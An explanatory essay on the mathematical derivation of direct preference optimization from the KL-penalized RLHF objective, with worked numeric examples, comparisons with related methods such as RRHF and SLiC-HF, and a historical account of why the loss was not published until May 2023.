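# Why direct preference optimization was not derived until 2023

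## How direct preference optimization is derived

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method in May 2023. Until then, developers mostly used a longer procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a second model to score answers, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single loss function, similar to the one used to train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

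Developers adopted direct preference optimization (DPO) quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert traces its use from the model Zephyr-β in October 2023 to Llama 3 Instruct and others. People are puzzled that it wasn't derived sooner, because the derivation takes a few lines of algebra and its parts were years old. Most proposed explanations of the delay concern a particular step of the algebra, so this section describes the procedure that DPO replaced and then works through the algebra.

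### The pipeline before DPO

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for picking actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers.

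RLHF usually has three stages. A good example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers write good answers, and the model trains to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and later training should not move the model too far from it.

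Next, labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and each ranking is split into pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Labelers compare answers instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this when they applied the approach to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

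From the comparisons developers fit a reward model, a network r(x,y) that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. To connect numbers with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a larger gap gives a more lopsided preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, who used the model for choices between short clips of a program's behavior, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Fitting r then means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l the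 other one, the loss for that pair is

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward does not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by hand, shifting the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations have an average reward of zero. The derivation of DPO depends on the fact that such a shift leaves the loss unchanged.

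In the last stage the policy trains against the reward model. The objective is

maximize: average of r(x,y) over answers y drawn from π, minus β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a policy can end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent, because their labelers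 judged only its style.

Because an answer is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they used reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, then the cycle repeats with new answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to remove the incentive for large changes in any one update by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO also requires a critic, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. A developer therefore has to manage four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

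### The derivation in four steps

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. Their probabilities under the reference policy are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, ln 2 (about 0.693) and ln 4 (about 1.386), so the more people like an answer, the less probable it is under the reference policy.

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already had. Written out for a single prompt, with the KL penalty inside the sum, it reads

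J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all answers y. In the example, a policy that stays at the reference probabilities collects an average reward of 0.485 and pays no penalty, so J = 0.485. A policy that always gives answer C collects 1.386 but pays a penalty of ln 5, about 1.609, and ends at −0.223. The best policy must lie somewhere between.

To find it exactly, pull the factor −β out of the sum and gather everything else under one logarithm:

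J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets, the reference policy reweighted by reward. It falls short because that quantity is not a probability distribution. In the example the reweighted values are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2 and 0.2 × 4, or 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and they add up to 1.9. The sum has a name taken from physics, the partition function:

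Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r)

The policy π now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is π_r. Ziegler and colleagues had already written down this closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective in 2019. In the example, π_r assigns probabilities of 0.5/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.8/1.9, or about 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. It scores J = ln 1.9, about 0.642, which is better than either policy tried above.

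The formula is exact, but for a real language model Z(x) can't be computed directly, because it sums a term for every possible continuation. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the sum would have more than 10^112 terms.

The next move is to read the formula backwards. It gives the best policy for a known reward, but one can just as well solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

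r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Writing the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it is the reparameterization on which DPO rests. Rafailov and colleagues call the first term the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference policy does, on a logarithmic scale. Any policy defines one, whether or not anybody ever trained a reward model. The example now looks like this:

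| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.263 | −0.642 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.421 | 0.744 |

Every implicit reward is 0.642 lower than the true reward, and this difference is log Z. The unknown sum still appears, but only as a constant shared by all answers to the prompt.

Last comes the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) enters once with a plus and once with a minus and drops out:

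P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The implicit rewards of C and A differ by 0.744 + 0.642 = 1.386, or ln 4, which is also the difference between their true rewards. The predicted probability that a person prefers C to A is therefore σ(ln 4) = 4/5 = 0.8, and calculating it does not require knowing that Z is 1.9.

What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ (θ stands for the network's weights) where the optimal policy stood, and to fit it to the recorded choices just as one would fit a reward model. This is the DPO loss, averaged over all comparisons in the data:

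L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, those of the two answers under the policy and under the reference policy, which a language model already computes when it processes a text. Rafailov and colleagues' code for the loss is a few lines long. Training needs no sampling from the model and no critic. Lambert warns that people often overlook that DPO still fits a reward model to the comparisons, though it takes the form of a policy instead of a separate network.

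### What a training step does

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which for one comparison is

−β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the current policy. The bracket is a direction: raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the other. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and close to 0 when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin.

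In the example, training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 for every pair, and each comparison has weight 0.5. When the policy is optimal, labelers comparing A with C still choose C four times in five, and each of those comparisons raises C's probability relative to A's with weight 0.2. One time in five they choose A, and that comparison has the opposite effect with weight 0.8. Since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, the updates cancel on average, leaving the policy unchanged.

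The weighting makes training settle at the RLHF optimum. A method that only raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others has no point where training settles. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method on summarization, and the model degenerated into repeating the word "when".

The loss constrains only the differences between the implicit rewards of answers, not their level. Suppose the data compare only A with C, and a policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.74 and 0.16. The implicit rewards of C and A again differ by ln 4, so this policy has exactly the same loss as the optimal one. But the probability of the preferred answer C has fallen from 0.2 to 0.16, and most of the probability has gone to B, which no labeler looked at. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows a milder form of this in a real training run, where the gap between chosen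 and rejected answers widens while the chosen ones can become less likely. Comparisons that also involve B would rule out this policy, but real data can never cover all possible answers.

### Whether the change of variables loses anything

A reader may suspect that DPO cannot represent some of the rewards people actually have, because it admits only functions of the form β log(π/π_ref), while an ordinary reward model can be any function of prompt and answer.

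Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues states that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref), and the appendix proves that there is exactly one such equivalent. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f. Equivalent rewards give the same predicted choices, since f(x) cancels in every comparison. They also have the same optimal policy, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies every term of the reweighted distribution and cancels when the terms are divided by their sum.

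The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward r. The result is equivalent to r, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the result equals β log(π_r/π_ref) by the third step of the derivation. In the example, the rewards (0, 0.693, 1.386) and (100, 100.693, 101.386) belong to one class, and so do the implicit rewards (−0.642, 0.051, 0.744). Only the implicit rewards have a partition function equal to 1, since reweighting the reference policy by them gives 0.263 + 0.316 + 0.421 = 1. Ouyang and colleagues had used the same freedom to choose a reward within a class to give their demonstrations an average reward of zero, whereas DPO uses it to make the intractable sum equal 1.

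The theorem requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every answer a probability above zero, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. Applying the result also requires assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to longer rankings and in which the sum also cancels.

A more consequential condition is that the derivation of the optimum assumes π can be any distribution. This assumption keeps the derivation short, but a real network has far fewer weights than there are prompts and answers, so it cannot represent every distribution. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show what can go wrong, using a toy policy with three answers and one adjustable weight. Raising the weight makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely,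 with the worst answer's probability between the two. If nearly all comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO raises the weight to fit them, and the average reward drops below its starting value. They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way, so the two methods give different results here.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection. If the reference policy favors the worse answer strongly enough, the optimal policy still favors it. In the example, when β rises to 2, the optimal probabilities become about 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302, so the model gives answer A most often even though people prefer C to A four times in five. Yang and colleagues infer that the derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy favors the answers people prefer,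 and that without this assumption DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives.

At β = 2 the implicit rewards of C and A still differ by exactly ln 4, so the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model remains valid, and the DPO loss is minimized by the same policy as before the change of variables. That policy may rank answers badly, but it is also RLHF's optimum, as Yang and colleagues grant. The arithmetic therefore supports only a narrower criticism, that any fault lies in the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

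These later criticisms do not make the derivation harder. It needs only logarithms, one standard inequality and a subtraction. The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, and OpenAI had been training language models on the penalized objective since 2019. Rafailov and colleagues call the closed-form optimum "straightforward to show" and cite earlier work for it. Mathematical difficulty therefore does not seem to explain why the loss was not derived until 2023.

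## How long the delay was, and counted from when

Whether DPO came late depends on when you start counting. Its oldest part was about 70 years old in 2023, but the first paper to bring all the parts together was less than four years old. Nobody could have had a use for DPO's loss in 1952, because there were no language models to train with it. A fair count therefore includes only the years when somebody had the parts and a reason to combine them.

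### The dates of the parts

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in *Biometrika* in 1952. The closed-form optimum came much later, from control theory. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described problems in which a controller incurs a KL penalty for changing how a system would move if left alone. The best controller is the system's own behavior reweighted by an exponential. Rafailov and colleagues trace their version of the formula to Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, who in 2007 trained robot controllers by giving each action a weight that grew exponentially with its reward.

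The algebra was available by 2007, but hardly anyone had a use for it. Two papers from 2017 came closer to having one. Natasha Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned a network that wrote melodies, rewarding it for following rules of music theory and penalizing it, through a KL term, for drifting from the original network. This is the RLHF objective, except that the reward didn't come from human feedback. In June of that year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained deep reinforcement learning agents on human comparisons. Their agents learned from scratch, so there was no reference policy and no KL penalty.

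In a paper published on September 18, 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on human comparisons with a KL penalty. The paper contains everything the derivation needs: the objective, its closed-form optimum and a model of how labelers choose. The labelers picked the best of four answers instead of the better of two, but the partition function still cancels.

The end of the delay is easier to establish than the start. Lambert (2024), in the Stanford guest lecture *Life after DPO*, dates the release of the DPO paper to May 29, 2023.

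| Starting point | Date | Time until DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 1952 | about 70 years |
| Exponential solution of KL-penalized control | 2006–2007 | about 16 years |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons | June 12, 2017 | 5 years 11 months |
| RLHF objective applied to a language model | September 18, 2019 | 3 years 8 months |
| OpenAI's summarization models | September 2, 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
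| InstructGPT | March 4, 2022 | 1 year 2 months |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | 6 months |

The DPO paper's reference list gives 2020 for Ziegler's paper and 2022 for the summarization paper. Those are the years of later revisions, so counting from them produces a delay that is too short.

September 2019 is the best starting point, because from then on a group of people had all the parts of DPO and worked daily on the problem it solves. For everyone else, a later date is more reasonable. The machine learning teacher Andrew Ng, in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, credits the InstructGPT paper with making RLHF a key algorithm for language models. Counted from that paper, the delay is under fifteen months, which is an ordinary interval between a method and its first big simplification and hardly needs a special explanation. The delay that needs explaining is mainly the one from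 2019 to 2022, when only a few people were doing RLHF, and the explanation lies mainly in what those people did.

### What would count as an explanation

A good explanation of those three years and eight months has to include an obstacle that held back people who had the problem. The obstacle must also have weakened by the spring of 2023, or the loss would have stayed undiscovered.

An explanation of the delay has to identify something that changed between 2019 and 2023. The partition function was no easier to compute in 2023 than in 2019, so that difficulty cannot by itself account for the date, although researchers may have come to regard it differently. The same applies to any claim that the derivation requires an unusual trick, since it required the same trick in both years.

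An obstacle that stayed the same can still help explain the delay if something else changed, such as the number of groups working on RLHF. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 2% chance per year of finding the loss. Five groups then have a 31% chance of finding it between September 2019 and May 2023, so it would not be surprising if they all missed it. Fifty groups have a 64% chance of finding it within a single year.

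There was only one discovery, and chance alone could have moved it by a year in either direction. An explanation can therefore show why 2023 was a more likely date than 2020, but not why the discovery came in May.

### How few people had the problem

The simplest explanation for the delay is that few groups outside large companies ran RLHF before 2023, so few people had any reason to simplify it. On this account, no particular error or prejudice kept people from deriving the DPO loss.

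Nobody seems to have published a count of RLHF groups by year, but author lists give a rough idea of how many people worked on it. OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 have 27 different authors. Anthropic's first large RLHF paper, from April 2022, has 31, three of whom had already co-written one of the OpenAI papers, which makes 55 people at the two companies. The true number is higher because DeepMind also had an RLHF project by then, but many of the 55 worked on labeling, infrastructure or evaluation and may never have thought much about the objective.

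Even fewer people worked on RLHF outside the companies. Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* describes one of the few open efforts, Carper AI, where Castricato helped build TRLX, a software library for RLHF. Lambert, the interviewer, guesses that Carper had five or more people on RLHF full-time and calls Castricato one of the few who worked on it before ChatGPT. Interest in the library surged when ChatGPT came out. Castricato recalls that the newcomers were bloggers, whereas his team had designed the software for companies with a thousand GPUs. Carper used about a hundred GPUs to train its largest models with PPO.

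The open chat models in Lambert's lecture follow a similar pattern. Alpaca appeared on March 13, 2023, Vicuna on March 30, Koala on April 3 and Dolly on April 12. All four learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The first model on his list to use RLHF is StableVicuna, which Carper released on April 28, one month before the DPO paper. In his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open that May, and that most models described as "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning.

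Outsiders had also lacked a capable model whose weights they could download, a public set of human comparisons, and a way to judge results without hiring labelers. The three experiments in the DPO paper show when each became available.

| Experiment | Model | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 large (2019) | generated with a sentiment classifier | the same classifier |
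| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J (2021) | OpenAI's TL;DR data (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B (April 2023) | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |

GPT-4 made evaluation cheap. Rafailov and colleagues checked its judgments of summaries against those of human volunteers. On comparisons involving DPO, GPT-4's choice matched a human's 67% or 70% of the time, depending on how it was prompted, while two humans agreed 65% of the time. So GPT-4 was about as good a judge of these summaries as another volunteer, and it could judge as many as the researchers would pay for.

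The film review experiment, in the first row of the table, is hard to reconcile with the deflationary account. It needed a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI had released in August 2019, a collection of reviews from 2011 and a classifier. It also tests the central claim most directly, because the true reward is known. Over 22 training runs, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. The derivation requires no hardware, and a university group could have run a very similar experiment in 2020. By 2021 such a group could have added the summarization experiment, with human judges in place of GPT-4.

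The lack of models and data therefore explains little about who could have found the loss, but more about who would have tried. A graduate student in 2021 could read about RLHF but had no chatbot to improve and no colleagues who were stuck on the same step. Two years later, both were easy to find. Ng presents DPO as proof that academics with modest computing resources can still do leading research on language models. That is true, but it was just as true in 2020, and by 2023 academics had gained a reason to work on this particular problem.

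Castricato makes the argument more bluntly. In June 2022 Charlie Snell and colleagues published implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which trains on a fixed dataset. It adds a component to a language model that estimates how much reward each possible next token will lead to, then shifts the model's probabilities accordingly. Castricato thinks that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, people would have built their tools around it instead of DPO. He calls the difference "just a timing thing", though he concedes that ILQL had stability problems and that DPO is simpler.

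That may well explain why so many developers took up DPO once it existed, but not why nobody had derived the loss before. ILQL matters more here as evidence that some researchers were already looking for a way to train language models offline half a year before ChatGPT.

The deflationary account easily meets the second of the two conditions, since the number of people with the problem rose steeply between November 2022 and May 2023. It does less well on the first. The 55 authors, or however many of them worked on the algorithm, had models, data, labelers and computing power, and they had a daily reason to want something simpler than PPO. A shortage of outsiders did not hold them back. One can fairly reply that they were few and that a small group can miss things by bad luck, as in the example with five groups. But this reply assumes that the loss was hard to notice, and that difficulty would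 still need explaining.

### Other attempts to simplify RLHF in early 2023

If the growing number of people was what mattered, several of them should have had similar ideas at about the same time, and to some extent they did. Between January and May 2023, at least four other groups published methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, without reinforcement learning, or without either.

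The closest in spirit was RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback"), which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba and Tsinghua University posted on April 11. They give the difficulty of PPO as their motive. RRHF needs one or two models in memory instead of PPO's four, and it adds about 30 lines to ordinary fine-tuning code. They tested it on Alpaca, which had been public for four weeks.

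RRHF scores an answer by the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens:

p_i = (1/|y_i|) · log π(y_i|x)

where |y_i| is the number of tokens. Given several answers to a prompt and a ranking of them, the loss is

L = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π(y_best|x)

The sum runs over all pairs in which answer j ranks above answer i. A pair adds to the loss only if the model gives the worse answer the higher score. The last term is the usual fine-tuning loss on the best answer.

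In the example from the derivation of DPO, answers A, B and C start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people like C best and A least. If each answer is treated as a single token, all three pairs are in the wrong order, and the sum is 0.511 + 0.916 + 0.405, or about 1.83. The sum falls to zero once no pair is in the wrong order, for instance when each answer has probability one third. After that only the last term has any effect, and it keeps raising the probability of C until the model always gives that answer. That policy does worse on the RLHF objective than the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, and their model never got that far. Human judges compared it with a PPO model and preferred the RRHF model 27 times and the PPO model 25 times, with 48 ties.

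RRHF thus has a different objective from DPO, but its paper contains a surprising amount of DPO. Yuan and colleagues write out the penalized reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), when they describe PPO. They remark that their trained model can also serve as a reward model, and that with human labels their procedure amounts to training one. Seven weeks later, Rafailov and colleagues put almost the same observation in the subtitle of their paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". But RRHF scores an answer by its log-probability, whereas DPO uses the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference policy's. Yuan and colleagues deliberately dropped the KL penalty, reasoning that it loses its function once the answers come from a fixed set. This also removed the objective from which they could have derived DPO's score.

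Google researchers posted SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) on May 17. Its loss for one comparison is

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_s|x)

where y_s is an answer from the supervised training data, and δ and λ are constants that the developer chooses. The first term asks for the preferred answer to lead by a margin of δ and then stops. The second keeps the policy near its starting point, which is the job that the reference policy does in DPO. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that SLiC-HF was out before DPO but did not catch on, "due to a combination of luck and effectiveness".

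Both methods build on research on summarization. Yuan and colleagues say they adapted their ranking loss from a 2022 summarization method, and SLiC-HF extends a method that Google published the same year. So the idea of pushing apart a language model's own log-probabilities for better and worse texts had been published before ChatGPT. Researchers applied it to human preferences about chatbots in early 2023.

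The two remaining methods come from robotics and simulated control. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, first posted at the end of January, complain less about reinforcement learning than about reward models. They trained one on preferences in a simulated hopping task and found that its predictions matched the true reward poorly. Their alternative measures how far the policy's actions lie, on average, from the actions in a recorded piece of behavior. With d_w for the distance to the preferred recording and d_l for the distance to the other, the loss is

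L = −log σ(d_l − d_w)

This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with the negative distance in place of the implicit reward. An and colleagues observe that it stays the same if both distances grow by an equal amount, so the policy can move away from the preferred behavior without increasing the loss. They therefore multiply d_l by a constant below 1, which makes the loss rise when both distances grow equally. DPO has the same weakness and can lower the probability of a preferred answer.

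However, they picked the distance because it seemed sensible and did not derive it from an objective. The method has no reference policy, and no theorem connects its result to reward maximization. It also uses two networks. Because they had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, they first trained a second network to predict preferences, then used its predictions to label a larger set of recordings.

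Offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), which Yachen Kang and colleagues posted on May 25, also uses no reward model. It compresses each recording into a short list of numbers and trains a policy that takes such a list as an instruction. It then searches for a list close to those of the preferred recordings and far from those of the others. OPPO thus uses the preferences to choose an instruction for the policy, whereas DPO uses them to change the policy's probabilities directly.

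These papers give only partial support to the idea that somebody else would soon have found DPO. None of the four methods starts from the penalized objective, solves it and derives the reward from the solution. The exception in those months is inverse preference learning, a control method posted five days before DPO, but it also came from Stanford. The other groups, like Rafailov and colleagues, wanted to remove some part of the usual procedure, but they didn't agree on which part.

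OPPO appeared at a conference whose submission deadline was in late January, so most of the work was ready four months before the paper was posted. Neither OPPO nor the paper by An and colleagues depended on open chat models for its control experiments. ChatGPT could have prompted RRHF and SLiC-HF, but it is a poor explanation for work on simulated robots that was complete or nearly complete two months after its release. The papers are good evidence that demand for a simpler method had become widespread by spring 2023, but weak evidence that this particular derivation was about to be found elsewhere. If the Stanford group had not found it, developers might have made do with something like SLiC-HF for some time.

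### Whether anyone derived it earlier

These are all publication dates, and a derivation can be older than the paper that contains it. The DPO paper's statement of contributions lists who did what, but not when. Archit Sharma started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression, a family of methods that goes back to Peters and Schaal. In discussions with Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov proposed reward models that score a text token by token, as a language model does, and he then derived the objective. The experiments with Pythia and GPT-4 can't be older than the spring of 2023. The derivation could be older, but probably not by much, since a group that had found it would have had little reason to wait.

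Someone inside a company could also conceivably have derived the loss years earlier and kept it private, but no sourced claim to that effect seems to exist. The only testimony on the point suggests the opposite. In Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast recorded around the end of 2023, Lambert says he asked a former OpenAI employee who had worked on some of the early RLHF papers about DPO, and the employee replied, "I wish we had thought of that".

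This is a secondhand remark by one unnamed person, who may not have known everything that colleagues had written down. It is still some evidence, because it comes from the group that had worked on the problem longest, and the speaker had no obvious motive for modesty. It also fits the deflationary account badly, because the speaker had the problem and the parts needed to solve it, and thinks the team could have had the idea.

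An earlier publication that everyone overlooked is a little easier to imagine. DPO itself was only moderately used at first. Lambert says people took until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings, and the developers of Zephyr-β got it to work well with learning rates around 5 × 10⁻⁷, which seemed strangely low at the time. A 2020 paper with the same loss, but no popular model trained with it, might have gone unread. But whoever wrote it would have had good reason to speak up once DPO became famous, and apparently nobody has.

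## Whether the partition function looked like an obstacle

If OpenAI's researchers had every part of DPO in 2019, something must have stopped them at the closed-form optimum. An obvious suspect is the partition function. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers knew the closed-form optimum, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
2. The formula contains Z(x), a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.
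3. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model.
4. Researchers therefore took the formula for a piece of theory with no practical use, and left it alone.

The formula was certainly known, but it was not prominent. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues note in a footnote to *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) that Ziegler's paper mentions it only briefly, without a reference or derivation. They supplied a proof in June 2022. The claims about computing the sum and giving up on the formula need more care, because researchers had been working around Z since 2007.

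### How far out of reach the sum is

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, limited most of their GPT-2 texts to 40 tokens. Going from the 24 tokens of Ziegler's continuations to 40 raises the number of possible texts from about 10^112 to about 10^188. A computer that had scored a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10^26. For a 500-token chatbot answer, the number of possible texts is about 10^2350.

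A language model's own probabilities must also sum to 1 over all these texts, which is easy to ensure because the model normalizes over the vocabulary at each position. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) calls this local normalization. A 40-token text requires 40 sums over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, or about two million additions. But a reward model scores only complete answers, so once the rewards change the probabilities, the normalizing sum has to run over complete answers.

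Estimating Z(x) is easier than the number of possible answers suggests. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers drawn from the reference policy, so one can estimate it from a sample. How well this works depends on how much exp(r/β) varies across those answers.

One of Go and colleagues' tasks gives a text a reward of 1 if it contains the word "amazing" and 0 otherwise. About one GPT-2 text in 1,000 contains it. If β is 0.1, the value they use in another experiment, then

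Z = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × e^10 ≈ 23

and 22 of the 23 come from that one text in a thousand. Someone who draws 100 texts will nine times out of ten see no "amazing" at all and conclude that Z is 1. Getting the typical error down to 10% takes about 91,000 texts. With prompts there is a separate Z(x) for each, and samples drawn for one prompt don't help with another. Most rewards are less lopsided than this one, but the example shows why a sum that one can estimate in principle may be expensive in practice.

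### How earlier algorithms got around it

Reward-weighted regression, Peters and Schaal's 2007 robot-control method, fits the policy to sampled actions, weighting each by its exponentiated reward, without ever computing the partition function.

The example with answers A, B and C shows why this is enough. Ten answers from its reference policy will on average include five A's, three B's and two C's. The weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the weighted totals are 5, 6 and 8. A model fitted to this weighted sample gives the answers probabilities of 5/19, 6/19 and 8/19, or 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. These are exactly the probabilities of the closed-form optimum. The model's probabilities sum to 1 by construction, so there is no need to compute Z, which is 1.9 here, or divide by it.

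Relative entropy policy search, which Peters, Mülling and Altün published in 2010, does need Z. Its user sets a limit on how far the new behavior may diverge from the old, and the algorithm finds the matching β by minimizing a function that contains log Z. To estimate Z, it replaces the full sum with an average over recorded samples. For the ten answers above, that average is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.9. The limit on divergence also helps keep the weights from becoming so unequal that the average is unreliable.

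Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published advantage-weighted regression in October 2019, two weeks after Ziegler's paper. They derive the closed-form optimum, Z included, and then train a network to match it. In the notation used for language models, the loss for one prompt is

L(x) = −(1/Z(x)) · Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · log π(y|x)

Here Z(x) only scales each prompt's loss, so it affects how much that prompt counts relative to others. If the network can represent any distribution, this scaling doesn't change the best policy for any prompt, and the algorithm leaves Z(x) out.

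Omitting the normalizing sum can matter for a real network. Adding ln 10, about 2.3, to all the rewards for one prompt makes that prompt count ten times as much, though it changes nobody's preferences. Peng and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the expected reward before taking the exponential. In the example, the expected reward is 0.485, and subtracting it lowers the sum from 1.9 to 1.17, so leaving the sum out changes the prompt's weight by only 17%. Advantage-weighted actor-critic, a successor from 2020, also omits the sum.

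Ordinary RLHF does not require computing Z either. Go and colleagues derive the gradient that moves a policy toward the closed-form optimum. In that gradient, log Z is multiplied by the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own answers, which is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. What remains is the usual gradient of reward with a KL penalty, so anyone who trained with PPO was already moving the policy toward the closed-form optimum without computing Z.

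Rafailov and colleagues add that the term would still be useful in PPO, since subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward makes the gradient less noisy. Some developers had instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a single-sample estimate of the term. If that answer has reward r, the estimate of Z(x) is exp(r/β), so the estimate of β log Z(x) is r.

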